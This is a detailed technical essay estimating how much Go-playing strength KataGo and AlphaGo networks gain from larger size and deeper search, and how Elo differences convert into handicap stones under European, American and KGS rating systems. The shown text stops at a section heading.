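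In the last days of the run, the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A high rate is useful while a network still has much to learn, but it keeps the parameters from settling, so lowering it near the end usually brings a quick gain in strength. The developers divided the rate by 7 for the two larger networks but only by 4 for the 20-block one. From day 145 to day 157, the 40-block network gained 229 points and the 20-block network gained 106. Part of the final 274-point gap therefore comes from the larger cut in learning rate rather than from size. The earlier gap of about 150 points may understate the effect of size, if a high learning rate hides more of a large network's strength than of a small one's.

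The comparisons involving extended 10-block and 15-block networks have a similar weakness. KataGo's page does not give their learning rates. If the developers had already lowered those rates, the small networks were closer to their best than the 20-block one was, and the true gain from size is higher than the table suggests. The small networks also learned from a stronger network's games. According to KataGo's release notes from the time, the 20-block network's extended training likewise used games played by the bigger networks. Training on such games is appropriate for measuring how much a network of a given size can learn, but the small network could not have reached the same level as quickly from its own games.

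Parameter count is an imperfect guide to a network's strength. The 30-block network has 17% more parameters than the 40-block b40c256, but the two were nearly level until day 96, and b40c256 led by 44 points on day 117. Depth and width do not contribute equally to strength, so two networks with the same number of parameters and the same training can differ by tens of points.

### A stronger network of the same size

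In late 2022, a new design changed KataGo's strength more than doubling the network's size had. KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!*, the notes to a January 2023 release, introduces networks with nested blocks, marked "nbt" in their names. An ordinary block works with the full number of channels, whereas a nested block compresses its input to fewer channels, passes it through smaller blocks, and expands it again. The accompanying network, b18c384nbt, also benefited from improved training. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of katagomo*, which collects the release notes of a KataGo offshoot for other board games, gives the network's size as 22 million parameters.

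Two forum users, PC_Screen and And, posted test matches with this network in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*. In 100 games against the strongest 20-block network, at 400 visits per move, it won 92, drew 1 and lost 7. By the Elo formula, that score of 92.5 to 7.5 is a lead of 436 points. The posted figure, 447 plus or minus 132, leaves out the draw. The winning network has fewer blocks but about the same number of parameters, so the result does not show how much strength a doubling of parameters adds.

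In other matches in the thread, the new design was about as strong as, or stronger than, much larger networks. With one second per move, the 18-block network scored 65 to 35 against the strongest 40-block one, which has about twice as many parameters. In 2,800 games at 400 visits per move, run by a user called Medwin, it finished slightly ahead of a 60-block network with about five times as many parameters. With one visit per move, so that search played almost no part, it scored 47 to 53 against the 60-block network over 100 games. The better design and training added at least as much strength as two doublings of size.

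The new network's speed also can't be predicted from its parameter count. On many machines it runs much faster than a 60-block network, but on some it is slower than a 40-block one. The formula for the old networks' computation per move therefore doesn't work across designs, and a network with ten times the parameters doesn't necessarily need ten times the computation.

Developers have made similar progress with very small networks. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, includes two by the contributor lionffen. b6c64 has only about 0.4 million parameters by the formula above, but may match or beat many of KataGo's old 10-block networks at equal visits. b24c64 has about 1.8 million and may compete with the old 15-block networks or the weaker 20-block ones. KataGo's original small networks were evidently much weaker than their size allowed, which is another reason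 to disregard the first three rows of the table of steps.

These small networks also allow a rough check on how much strength doubling the parameters adds. If b24c64 is as strong as the 15-block networks of g170, it would be rated between 512 and 935 on that scale. The final b40c256 network is then 984 to 1,407 points stronger with 27 times as many parameters, or 210 to 300 points per doubling. If b6c64 lies between the two 10-block ratings, the same calculation gives 240 to 330. Lionffen's networks benefited from five more years of progress in training, so a comparison with a 40-block network trained by the same methods would show a larger gain per doubling. The check depends on the judgement that these networks are roughly equal to the older ones. In addition, b24c64 may play poorly in unfamiliar positions because lionffen appears to have tuned it for matches against superhuman opponents.

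### Why ratings among related networks run high

All the g170 figures come from games between KataGo networks. Ratings based on such games tend to exaggerate differences. For example, Tian and colleagues rated each snapshot of their training run only against the one before it and added up the gains, so a network's rating rose whenever it beat its immediate predecessor, even if it had become worse against older versions or other programs.

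Suppose each new network wins 60% of its games against the last, a gain of 70 Elo points. After ten such gains, the total is 704 points, so the newest network should beat the oldest in 98% of games. But if the networks have partly learned to exploit weaknesses specific to their predecessors, the newest may win only 90%, which corresponds to 382 points. Comparing more intermediate networks can widen this discrepancy. Tian and colleagues obtained higher ratings when they compared snapshots every 25,000 training steps than every 50,000, although the networks were the same. They then played a full tournament among the snapshots, rated each against a weighted mixture of all the others, and found a decline in strength between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that the chain of comparisons had not shown.

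KataGo's ratings avoid the worst of this because the developers pair each network with a wide variety of others. Even so, Wu, who writes in the forum thread as lightvector, advises readers to trust only differences between networks of similar strength. A rating gap of 1,150 points means that the stronger network wins about 3 games to 1 against opponents that win 3 to 1 against others, and so on through six such links. The gap implies that the stronger network would win 750 games for each one it loses to the weaker network, but no one has necessarily seen that happen. According to KataGo's project page, networks 400 points apart might not score exactly 10 to 1 in a direct match, though the result should be close.

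Inflation matters more when a rating gap is measured through a long chain of opponents. The gap of more than 3,000 points between the 6-block and 40-block networks depends almost entirely on such a chain. A gap of 158 points between two networks in the same pool needs no long chain, and direct games could confirm it. As with the agents in the small games, however, even a direct match between KataGo networks is weak evidence of how each would do against people.

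The public run has the same limitation: KataGo's website says its ratings, based on about 2 million games by July 2026, may be "mildly inflated" because the networks only play each other. It also warns that the games give both sides equal visits, which favours larger networks. Equal visits suit the LessWrong estimate, but not someone looking for the strongest program on a given computer. Wu at first kept a 60-block network out of regular use because its strength did not yet justify the extra computation.

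### Larger networks since 2024

The public run moved to larger networks of the nested design in May 2024 with b28c512nbt, which has about 2.8 times as many parameters as b18c384nbt. It ran as slowly as the old 60-block networks, but early tests suggested that it would beat the 18-block ones even at equal time. If so, its better predictions more than made up for its fewer visits. This is evidence that larger networks still add strength at this level, although it doesn't show how much they add at equal visits.

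Training conditions kept changing along with network size. The official run keeps its learning rate high so that its networks can continue to learn, but this makes them somewhat weaker in the short term. In late 2024, a group of competitive users trained a network called FD3 at much lower learning rates, and by April 2025 it was probably as strong as the official networks or slightly stronger.

In March 2026, the KataGo site added a new 28-block network trained by a contributor called hzy with support from the company ZhiziGo. It has the same shape as the official b28c512nbt and learned mostly from the same public games, but hzy used a different optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The network's name suggests that this was Muon, which the May 2026 release notes, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe as much faster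 at training than the earlier optimizers. On 8 April, the site added b40c768nbt from the same source, with about 3.2 times as many parameters as the 28-block networks. By July it was the strongest network with a reliable rating. It had also learned from additional data, so its lead over the official 28-block network reflects both more parameters and different training. Comparing the two ZhiziGo networks would be a better test of size, but their training data also differ.

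KataGo changed its network design again with version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026. This was the first official version to support transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer can relate each point on the board to every other point in a single step, instead of only to its neighbours. The developers describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and the strongest network on the site is now a transformer, tf3-b11c768. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports significantly stronger play at the same number of playouts and about the same speed, but gives no Elo figures.

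Like the gain from the nested blocks of 2022, this improvement comes more from a better design than from a larger network. The strongest networks of 2020 and 2026 differ greatly in size and strength, but comparing them therefore cannot show how much strength doubling a network's size adds. To measure that, one could train several transformers of different sizes with the same optimizer on the same games until none of them improves, then play them against each other at equal visits.

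### A range for the gain per doubling

The fair comparisons in g170 give between 93 and 288 Elo points per doubling, excluding the 60 points of day 47, when the 40-block network had only just caught up. The lower values come from networks still training at a high learning rate. The higher ones come from the step between 15 and 20 blocks and from the final stage of the run, where the larger networks had their learning rates cut more. The check with lionffen's small networks suggests a value in the upper part of the range, but rating inflation is a reason to discount all of these numbers somewhat.

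The developer of the KataGo offshoot gave a much lower figure, guessing that in another board game a network one fiftieth the size would be 400 to 600 points weaker at equal search. That is 70 to 105 points per doubling. The guess deserves little weight here because the developer had not tested it and it concerns a different game.

The data are inconclusive on whether the gain shrinks as networks grow. The step from 15 to 20 blocks adds more strength than the step from 20 to 40 did on day 117, but about as much as the step from 20 to 40 did after the learning-rate cuts. Wu's rule of thumb, from experience with many games, is that Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of a model's size, which would make the gain constant for each doubling in size.

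Doubling the size of a Go network plausibly adds 100 to 300 Elo points at equal visits and with ample training, and about 200 is a reasonable single estimate. A gain of 200 points gives the larger network an expected score of 76% against one half its size. It corresponds to a size exponent of about 1.7, nearly twice the value for Connect Four and Pentago. Larger networks therefore gain more strength in Go than in those games, unless network design explains the difference.

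The range is best supported for networks with about 3 to 50 million parameters that search 1,200 positions per move, which are already very strong. KataGo's first run reached about the level of Leela Zero's 130th network, which the project page describes as on the edge of superhuman play. The extended 10-block network of g170, with fewer than 3 million parameters, nearly matches Leela Zero's 150th. The fair comparisons therefore start roughly at the top of the human range. Below that level, the only comparison from g170 is between 6 and 10 blocks, measured during the first two days of training. Applying 200 points per doubling to human players thus means extrapolating to weaker networks that nobody has compared fairly.

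## Search during play as a substitute for a larger network

The ratings of KataGo's g170 networks come from games with 1,200 visits per move. The same networks would play at a different level with more or fewer visits, so the strength of a network of a given size can only be stated for a particular amount of search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero with a 40-block network was rated 5,185 Elo when it searched for five seconds per move. The raw network, which played the move with the highest policy probability without searching, was rated 3,055.

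Search therefore added 2,130 points without changing the network's parameters. Based on KataGo's networks, each doubling of size adds an estimated 200 points, so a network would have to be about 1,600 times as large to gain as much. That is more than the factor of 1,000 in the LessWrong comment.

### How well a network plays without search

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in 2015. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of attacks on KataGo, similarly estimates that one of KataGo's 40-block networks plays at the level of a weak professional without search, with a rating of about 2,738 on the scale of goratings.org, which rates professionals.

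The KataGo estimate depends on a long chain of comparisons. It starts from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against leading professionals and assumes that the program would win at least 90% of games against the best human, although 20 straight wins statistically support only about 83%. The other comparisons involve older networks and different numbers of visits. In one direct match, the 40-block network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older 15-block network with 1,600 visits per move. The 40-block network was about 820 points weaker, despite having nearly five times as many parameters and far more training.

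An informal test by the forum user "And" also suggests that KataGo plays at a high level with only one playout per move. Under that limit, it won 14 of 20 games against a version of the commercial program Zen labelled 9 dan.

A raw network can also have weaknesses that its rating does not show. In the study of attacks, an opponent that played random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible won 45% of its games against the 40-block network when the network played Black without search. With four or more visits per move, the network rarely lost to such strategies.

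### Trading training for search in Hex

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) points out that a network whose first guess was always the best move would gain nothing from search. Better training should therefore reduce the need for search, and Jones measured this effect in Hex. He took agents trained on a 9-by-9 board with searches of 64 positions per move and had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions. To reach the same strength, agents with ten times the training compute needed about one-fifteenth of the search compute, down to a search of a single position.

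If an agent reaches a certain rating by examining 225 positions per move, then with ten times the training and a network of the same size, it needs only 15 positions to reach that rating. With 100 times the training, it needs only one, so the raw network is as strong as the original agent with search. Jones measures search by the amount of arithmetic rather than the number of positions, and a network four times as large does about four times as much arithmetic per position. If a tenfold increase in training goes into a network of that size, the number of positions therefore falls by a factor of about 60 instead of 15.

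In Hex, ten times the training compute adds about 510 Elo points, so 15 times the search should add about the same. Fifteen times is 3.9 doublings, so each doubling of search should add about 130 points.

Whether training more in order to search less saves compute depends on how much the program will play. Let T be the compute used to train the original agent and P the compute for all the search it will ever do. The better-trained agent uses 10T + P/15 in total, which is less than T + P when P is more than about 9.6 times T. Training more therefore saves compute for a program that millions of people use every day, but not for one that plays a single tournament.

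Jones had expected search to add strength with much less compute than training, and was surprised that the two traded almost evenly. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's evaluations across every position that might arise. He tested the trade only in Hex, on a board small enough for perfect play, and the rate could be quite different in Go.

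### What a doubling of visits adds in Go

The first few visits add little strength. The selection formula uses the first visit to evaluate the current position and the second to try the move with the highest policy probability, so a two-visit search plays the same move as the raw network. A small search seldom departs from the policy, so training on its results improves the policy little. Wu therefore had KataGo search 600 positions, later 1,000, on a quarter of its self-play moves and trained the policy only on those moves. KataGo searched 100 to 200 positions on the remaining moves, which let it finish more games.

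After this slow start, the gains become large. The 40-block network in the study of attacks gained 325 points with 8 playouts and 1,762 with 512. That is an average of 108 points for each of the first three doublings and 240 for each of the next six. At 512 playouts, the network's estimated rating was 4,500, over 600 points above the best human.

*Modeling elo ratings for katago 18b and 28b networks* (2024), a blog post, describes games between two of KataGo's nested networks at many combinations of visits. In a statistical model fitted to the results, doubling the visits adds 181 Elo points for the 18-block network and 187 for the 28-block one. The model assumes every doubling adds the same number of points, so it cannot show whether the gain shrinks as visits increase.

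Tian and colleagues tested whether doubling the search adds less strength as search grows. They had ELF OpenGo play against itself with twice as many visits on one side, starting from 800 visits and going up to 25,600. The side with more search won 80% to 90% of its games as White but only 55% to 75% as Black, and its win rate as Black fell towards 50% as visits rose. They see this as a possible ceiling for Black, though it may instead reflect the points White receives for moving second, which could decide more games as play improves. If the side with double the search wins 90% as White and 50% as Black at the highest visit counts, its leads are 382 and 0 Elo, so a doubling is still worth 191 Elo on average. Tian and colleagues report about 200 Elo per doubling overall, and they found a similar value when two different networks played each other.

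The gains from added hardware shrank most clearly in the original AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes tests in which DeepMind varied the hardware while holding thinking time at two seconds per move. Going from one search thread (a search process that runs alongside others) to two added 190 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 89. Doubling the graphics processors from one to two added 557 points, the next doubling added 112, and the one after that added 40.

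| Program | Increase in search | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 40 blocks | No search to 8 playouts | 108 |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | 8 to 512 playouts | 240 |
| KataGo, 18 and 28 nested blocks | Various, fitted model | 181 and 187 |
| ELF OpenGo | 800 to 25,600 visits | About 200 |
| KataGo, older 15-block network | 1,600 to 80,000 visits, extrapolated | 148 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 1 to 4 threads | 181 |
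| AlphaGo, one machine | 4 to 32 threads | 101 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 176 to 280 graphics processors | 42 |

AlphaGo's figures exaggerate the decline because the visits added by extra hardware are of lower quality. Parallel threads must choose positions before the other threads' results arrive, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) notes that fewer threads generally give stronger play for a fixed number of visits. The KataGo figures are also weak evidence of a decline, since the value of 148 comes from a different network and from extending a roughly straight line. A doubling of visits is probably worth around 200 points between ten and several thousand visits. It is worth less at very low visit counts and must eventually be worth less at high ones, but nobody has shown exactly where that happens for Go.

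### Equal visits, equal time and equal compute

Doubling the visits is thus worth about as much as doubling the network. This has an awkward consequence when both networks run on the same computer with the same time per move, because the larger one examines fewer positions. Roughly,

gain at equal time = gain at equal visits − Elo per doubling of visits × log2(slowdown).

Suppose doubling a network's size adds 200 points at equal visits but halves its speed, and the halved search loses 180 points. The net gain is then 20 points, so closing a gap of 1,000 points would take 50 doublings instead of five.

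The 2016 AlphaGo paper compared policy networks with 128, 192 and 256 channels, trained on the same human games, with and without search. Without search, the 128-channel network won 36% of its games against the 192-channel network, and the 256-channel network won 67%. This puts the largest network 223 Elo points ahead of the smallest, or about 115 points per doubling of parameters. In the full program, where a slower network means less search, the versions with the smallest and largest networks won 53% and 55% of their games against the version with the 192-channel network. The largest network's advantage over the smallest fell to 14 points, or 7 per doubling.

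Silver and colleagues also tried averaging the largest network's output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, this raised the network's win rate from 67% to 69%. But each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 7, and in the full program the win rate fell from 55% to 5%.

Which of KataGo's 18-block and 28-block networks is stronger can depend on whether they are given equal visits or equal time. The larger has about 2.8 times as many parameters and, according to the model in the blog post, is 117 points stronger at 512 visits each. On a laptop with a single search thread, it ran at about two thirds of the smaller network's speed, and the two were equally strong at five seconds per move. With the number of threads recommended for each network, the smaller ran at 379 visits per second and the larger at 165. At those speeds and one second per move, the larger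 network is 110 points weaker according to the model, which does not account for the strength lost to parallel search.

These results are for an early version of the 28-block network. KataGo's developers expected the May 2024 version to win even at equal time. Longer thinking times also help the larger network, since its lead in the fitted model grows with the number of visits. Leela Zero users noticed the same thing in the forum thread *LZ's progression*, where they discussed how much thinking time a 40-block network would need to overtake a smaller one. On a weak computer, that time could be too long to be practical.

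If two networks get the same total compute for training and play combined, the benefit of the larger one depends on the size of the smaller one. A network that is too small for its budget gains from being larger, but one already at the best size gains nothing from doubling, because it would have to learn from fewer games or search less. The best size depends on how many games the program will play, as in the Hex example.

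### Which rule suits a comparison with people

Comparing networks at equal visits is a closer analogy to human play than comparing them at equal time. Human opponents play with the same clock, but each has their own brain, and there is no reason to think that a gifted player reads out variations more slowly than a weak one. A larger network does search more slowly on a given chip, because the chip can only do so much arithmetic per second. Giving each network enough hardware to search at the same speed removes that difference and amounts to equal visits. Equal time is the right rule for someone choosing a program to run on their own computer.

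Comparing at equal total compute suits questions about what a budget can buy, since developers pay for both training and use. But it fits the trained range poorly, because the networks that correspond to that range have finished training, however much compute that took.

Equal visits is therefore the best rule for the LessWrong estimate, but it leaves open how many visits to allow. People read ahead, but they examine far fewer positions than a program with 1,200 visits. *Matilda* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on how much search belongs in a model of human play. It tests whether adding search results to a KataGo network trained to imitate people improves the network's predictions of human moves. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points for professionals but hardly changed for amateurs of 5 dan and above. Amateurs may still read ahead, since a network trained on their moves can pick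 up the results of their reading. But the finding suggests that a network with little or no search is a reasonable stand-in for an amateur, and that modelling a professional takes somewhat more search.

With so little search, doubling the network's size may add less than the 200 points estimated at 1,200 visits. In the model fitted to KataGo's 18-block and 28-block networks, the larger network leads by only 60 points at a single visit, about half its lead at 512. AlphaGo's policy networks gained about 115 points per doubling at strengths within the human range. Without search, the version DeepMind used in matches was rated between programs ranked 2 dan and 6 dan on the Go server KGS. These networks learned from human games rather than self-play, however, so they are not AlphaZero-style networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* provides evidence against a smaller gain at low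 search, since it shows about the same gap between KataGo networks at every number of visits. Overall, the lower half of the range from 100 to 300 points seems more plausible for amateur play than the upper half.

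## Converting rating differences into handicap stones

The gains from larger networks and deeper search are measured in Elo points, but the human range in the LessWrong comment is measured in stones. As the European ratings showed, a stone is worth more Elo at higher levels, because strong players are better at keeping a lead. However, a stone is worth about the same number of points in the game's score at every level.

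### What a stone is worth in points

Komi, the compensation White receives for moving second, gives a rough value for a stone. Fair komi is probably about 7 points, as one contributor guesses in Uberdude's *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19. Without komi, Black would start an even game about 7 points ahead, or about 7 points behind if White moved first. One extra move is therefore worth about 14 points. Labelle (2021) also assumes 14 points in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, a web page that collects estimates of Elo per stone.

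In a handicap game, Black's stones go on the board first, White makes the next move, and White normally gives up the komi. A handicap of "one stone" therefore only means that Black moves first without paying komi, which is worth 7 points. Every further stone is a whole extra move and adds 14. With H stones, Black's lead is roughly

14 × H − 7 = 14 × (H − 0.5) points,

or 21 points for two stones and 49 for four. KataGo's estimate for two stones is slightly lower, about 18.5 points. The exact lead depends on the scoring rules and on any komi that remains, and successive stones need not all be worth the same.

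European ratings allow for the same half stone. According to the European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system*, a handicap of H stones offsets a gap of H − 0.5 ranks. A 5-kyu and a 2-dan player are six ranks apart, so the customary six stones leave the stronger player with an advantage of half a rank.

### Why a stone decides more games between strong players

The European rating formula gives a player with a one-rank advantage a 58% chance of winning at 10 kyu, 65% at 1 dan and 78% at 7 dan. Suppose that one rank equals a 14-point head start at every level, and that final margins follow a bell curve around the expected margin. To produce those winning chances, the standard deviation of the margin would have to be 69 points at 10 kyu, 37 at 1 dan and 18 at 7 dan. Real margins don't follow a neat bell curve, and many games end in resignation, but the calculation shows roughly how much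 steadier play would have to become to explain the rise in winning chances.

Professional results fit the pattern. According to statistics Labelle cites, one point of komi changes Black's share of wins by 3.1 percentage points. In the same simple model, that means the score has a standard deviation of about 13 points. Between perfect players the standard deviation would be zero, and half a point of komi would decide every game.

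The best programs play better than professionals but not perfectly. In DeepMind's 2018 evaluation, AlphaZero won 68.9% of its games against AlphaGo Zero as White and 53.7% as Black. These scores correspond to Elo leads of 138 and 26, so playing White was worth about 56 Elo to either program. If fair komi is 7 and White received 7.5, that advantage came from half a point of komi. By Labelle's figures, half a point is worth about 11 Elo among professionals. The comparison is crude, since nobody has proved what fair komi is, but it suggests that a stone is worth far more Elo between programs at this level than between people.

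### Rating formulas in Europe, America and online

The European Go Federation (EGF) sets 1 dan at a rating of 2,100 and each rank at 100 points. These points are not Elo points. A separate formula converts a rating difference into a winning chance, and the federation changed it on 4 April 2021, as a notice on the European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe* records. A third-party software library documented on docs.rs implements the new version. If two players have ratings a and b, the first player's expected score is

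E = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − a) / (3300 − b))^7).

In Bradley-Terry terms, playing strength is proportional to 1 / (3300 − rating)^7. A player rated 2,100 is 1,200 points below 3,300, and a player rated 2,200 is 1,100 below, so the stronger player's odds of winning are (1200/1100)^7, or 1.84 to 1. These odds correspond to an expected score of 65% and a gap of 106 Elo points. The same 100 rating points give the stronger player a larger advantage at higher levels because they are a larger share of the remaining distance to 3,300.

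For handicap games, the formula adds 100 × (H − 0.5) to the weaker player's rating, where H is the number of handicap stones. A 5-kyu player rated 1,600 who takes six stones therefore counts as 2,150 against a 2-dan player rated 2,200, and the 2-dan player should win 58% of such games.

The next table gives a player's expected score against an opponent one rank lower under four systems. Labelle supplies the values for the American Go Association and KGS. The association used a constant of about 270 Elo per stone, while KGS used 148 for players from 30 to 5 kyu and 226 for players of 2 dan and above.

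| Weaker player | EGF since 2021 | EGF before 2021 | American association | KGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 56% | 62% | 83% | 70% |
| 10 kyu | 58% | 66% | 83% | 70% |
| 5 kyu | 60% | 69% | 83% | 70% |
| 1 dan | 65% | 73% | 83% | 70–79% |
| 4 dan | 70% | 76% | 83% | 79% |
| 7 dan | 78% | 81% | 83% | 79% |

The systems disagree most about weak players. Labelle calls the American constant clearly too high for them, and found that even the older European curve did not fit the federation's results from 2006 to 2015. His page predates the 2021 change, which moved the European formula in the direction he wanted.

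In the forum thread *Revised European go ratings* (2017), Dave de Vos, who posts there as gennan, reports that the original system's designer, Aleš Cieply, found this mismatch around 2001. Cieply fitted a curve with the same constants, 7 and 3,300, that appear in the present formula. But he attributed the mismatch to the way most tournaments pair their players, and the federation kept the old curve for another twenty years.

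De Vos's analysis led to the revision. According to the thread *New EGF algorithm implemented*, the new curve is a smooth fit to results averaged over all games, most of which involve players with established ratings. That makes it the best available evidence on amateurs, though Labelle points out that noisy ratings bias any such fit. Some players listed one rank apart are really equal, and others are two ranks apart. This pulls observed winning rates towards 50%, so the true value of a rank is probably somewhat higher than the results suggest.

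The ranks have also shifted. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* describes evidence that a player who was 2 dan in 2000 would have become 1 dan by 2020 without playing any worse. The federation revised its rating system, and in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, a forum thread that reproduces the announcement, Lorenz Trippel writes that the revision raised many players around 1 dan by a little less than a rank. An error of one rank matters little at 1 dan, where it changes the value of a stone by about 10 Elo points, but at 7 dan it changes the value by more than 30.

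### A conversion that goes wrong

In the 2018 thread, Uberdude listed ratings on the scale DeepMind used in its papers, with the best human at about 3,600 and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. Another participant, John Fairbairn, converted that gap into handicap stones. He took Fan Hui, at about 3,000, and Lee Sedol, at about 3,600, to be close to three stones apart, which makes a stone worth about 200 Elo. On that basis he put AlphaGo Zero about nine stones above the best human, although the gap of 1,585 divided by 200 is 7.9. He doubted the result and found even half that many stones hard to believe.

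His starting value is uncertain. Fairbairn said three stones might be too generous for the two professionals but could not believe the gap was less than two. If it is two, a stone is worth 300 Elo and AlphaGo Zero's lead falls to 5.3 stones. Labelle derives almost the same value, 302, from the komi statistics, which he calls a bold extrapolation.

The larger mistake is to keep any such value fixed over the next 1,585 points. Labelle suggests that the top professionals may be close to 10 dan on the amateur scale, a European rating of 3,000. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,585 Elo means odds of about 9,200 to 1. Under the European formula, such odds reduce the distance to 3,300 by a factor of 9,200^(1/7), or 3.7. If the best human is rated 3,000, which is 300 points below 3,300, then AlphaGo Zero is 81 points below, at 3,219, and the gap between them is only 2.2 stones.

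De Vos had made a similar conversion a year earlier with his own version of the curve. He extended the federation's professional scale, on which each grade is worth 30 rating points, beyond its top grade of 9 dan. This put AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, at "12 dan" and AlphaGo Zero at "20 dan". AlphaGo Zero was therefore 330 points, or 3.3 stones, above a 9-dan professional.

These smaller answers depend on the European formula's assumption that infinite strength corresponds to a rating of 3,300, or 13 dan. Under that assumption, no program can be more than three stones above a 10-dan player, however many games it wins. Labelle also places perfect play at about 13 dan, based on a common estimate that it is three ranks above the top professionals. But the formula's 3,300 comes from a fit to tournament games between people, almost all of them far below that level. The contributor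 who guessed at fair komi put perfect play more than three and fewer than nine stones above a top professional. The formula shows that a stone can't be worth 200 Elo at every level, but it can't establish that the true gap is 2.2 stones.

The figure of 1,585 Elo is also unreliable, because it joins ratings from human games to ratings from games between programs. The main evidence connecting AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version rated 4,858, to human ratings is its 60 wins in 60 online games against top professionals. Its rating is 1,258 points above the best human's, which implies about 1,400 wins for every loss. Sixty straight wins show, with 95% confidence, only that it wins at least 95% of its games, a lead of about 520 points. The other 327 points come from AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 match win over Master, and ratings from games between related programs tend to be too high.

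De Vos had the same difficulty matching his European scale to professional ratings. He estimated the offset from a few players who appeared on both lists, and warned in *Revised European go ratings* that it could drift over time and that readers should not attach much meaning to it.

Even a correct Elo rating would not be enough to predict how well a program plays when it gives handicap stones. Uberdude recalled a series in which Leela Zero crushed a professional known as Haylee in an even game and again when she had two stones. He would have expected a human who won like that to beat her at three stones too, but Haylee won that game easily because Leela Zero began to play silly moves. It had trained on even games, and a program that judges moves only by the chance of winning has little basis for choosing between them when it starts far behind.

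Participants in the thread suggested ways around this. One, mitsun, proposed an even game in which the program passes whenever its estimate would still favor it afterwards, and the number of passes measures the gap. Bill Spight objected that a pass near the end loses far fewer points than one in the opening, so the count would probably exceed the proper handicap. Fairbairn suggested even games in which the human plays for a much larger komi that is not entered into the program. But a program of that generation would give away points once it was safely ahead, because it was not rewarded for a larger margin. The most direct test is still a handicap match, such as the one in 2026, against a program that has learned to play with a handicap.

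### What a single number leaves out

Elo ratings and handicap stones both describe a player's strength with one number, so neither can represent three players who beat each other in a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three have the same rating, and the Elo formula predicts an even score for each pair, although one player always wins.

Strong Go programs, including KataGo, have lost to much weaker opponents trained to exploit one specific weakness. Human amateurs can beat such an opponent, although they would have no chance against the program it defeats. Developers have trained their programs against known attacks, which helps against those attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attacks still beat every defence tested. A rating far above the best human's therefore describes average results against ordinary opponents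 and does not rule out losses to a specialised one.

Rating formulas also differ in how they add up advantages, even when the order of the players is clear. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Elo formula used for networks gives A a 94.1% chance against C. The version based on the normal distribution, which Labelle uses for the American ratings, gives 95.4%. These differences accumulate over a long chain of opponents.

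Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network to estimate players' strength from their moves. They used 495,000 games from the online platform Fox, split equally among 11 groups from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan. The network gives each move a Bradley-Terry strength score. The method then averages the scores over a player's games and picks the rank with the closest average. With 15 games, it was correct over 80% of the time, whereas an earlier method reached 49% with 100 games. With six games, it was within one rank 99% of the time.

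The network can also estimate ranks that were missing from its training data. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on the strongest and weakest groups, it needed 38 games instead of 15 to pass 80%. Evidently the moves reflect a common scale across ranks, and a single number captures a good deal about human players.

Turning that scale back into results is harder. Chen and colleagues used the scores to make a program play at a chosen rank. Against its 5-dan setting, the program won 73.6% of its games when set to 9 dan and 20.8% when set to 1 dan. Each pair of settings is four ranks apart, so the differences are only 45 and 58 Elo per rank, about half or less of what the European formula gives for dan players. Fox's ranks need not be a stone apart, but the program probably also copies the style of a rank better than its results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model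 cannot capture cycles, and suggest adding scores that depend on the opponent.

### Elo per stone by level

The table below lists the European formula's values alongside the other estimates. Each formula value is for the step from the level shown to one rank above it. Some of the comparison figures are only settings in a rating system, but DeepMind's 2016 tests of AlphaGo are closer to a direct measurement. In some of the test games, three older programs received four stones while White kept the komi, a net advantage of about three stones. Labelle uses the change in the programs' ratings to calculate 153 Elo per stone at 2 to 6 dan on KGS and 187 at 6 to 10 dan.

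| Level | EGF formula | Other estimates | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 39 | 87 (old EGF), 148 (KGS) | 30–150 |
| 10 kyu | 57 | 116 (old EGF), 148 (KGS) | 50–100 |
| 1 dan | 106 | 153 (programs), 174 (old EGF) | 90–160 |
| 4 dan | 143 | 153 (programs), 226 (KGS) | 130–220 |
| 7 dan | 222 | 187 (programs), 248 (old EGF) | 180–250 |
| 9-dan professional | 396, extrapolated | 191 (DeepMind talk), 302 (komi) | 200–400 |
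| Best programs | No usable value | None | Unknown, probably higher |

The ranges are judgements that give most weight to the European formula between 10 kyu and 7 dan, where many games support it. The evidence at 20 kyu is poor because the old European system had no lower rank and put many weaker players there, so Labelle disregards its results below about 12 kyu. The value from the DeepMind talk comes from a remark that a player one stone stronger wins about 75% of games. That rate fits strong amateurs better than top professionals.

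Errors in these values partly cancel over a wide span if the conversion follows the curve. From 1 dan to 7 dan, the distance to 3,300 halves from 1,200 to 600, so playing strength grows by a factor of 2^7, or 128, and the six stones are worth 843 Elo. Using the 1-dan value for every stone would give 636 Elo, and using the 7-dan value would give 1,332.

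## How many stones separate beginners, amateurs, professionals and the best programs

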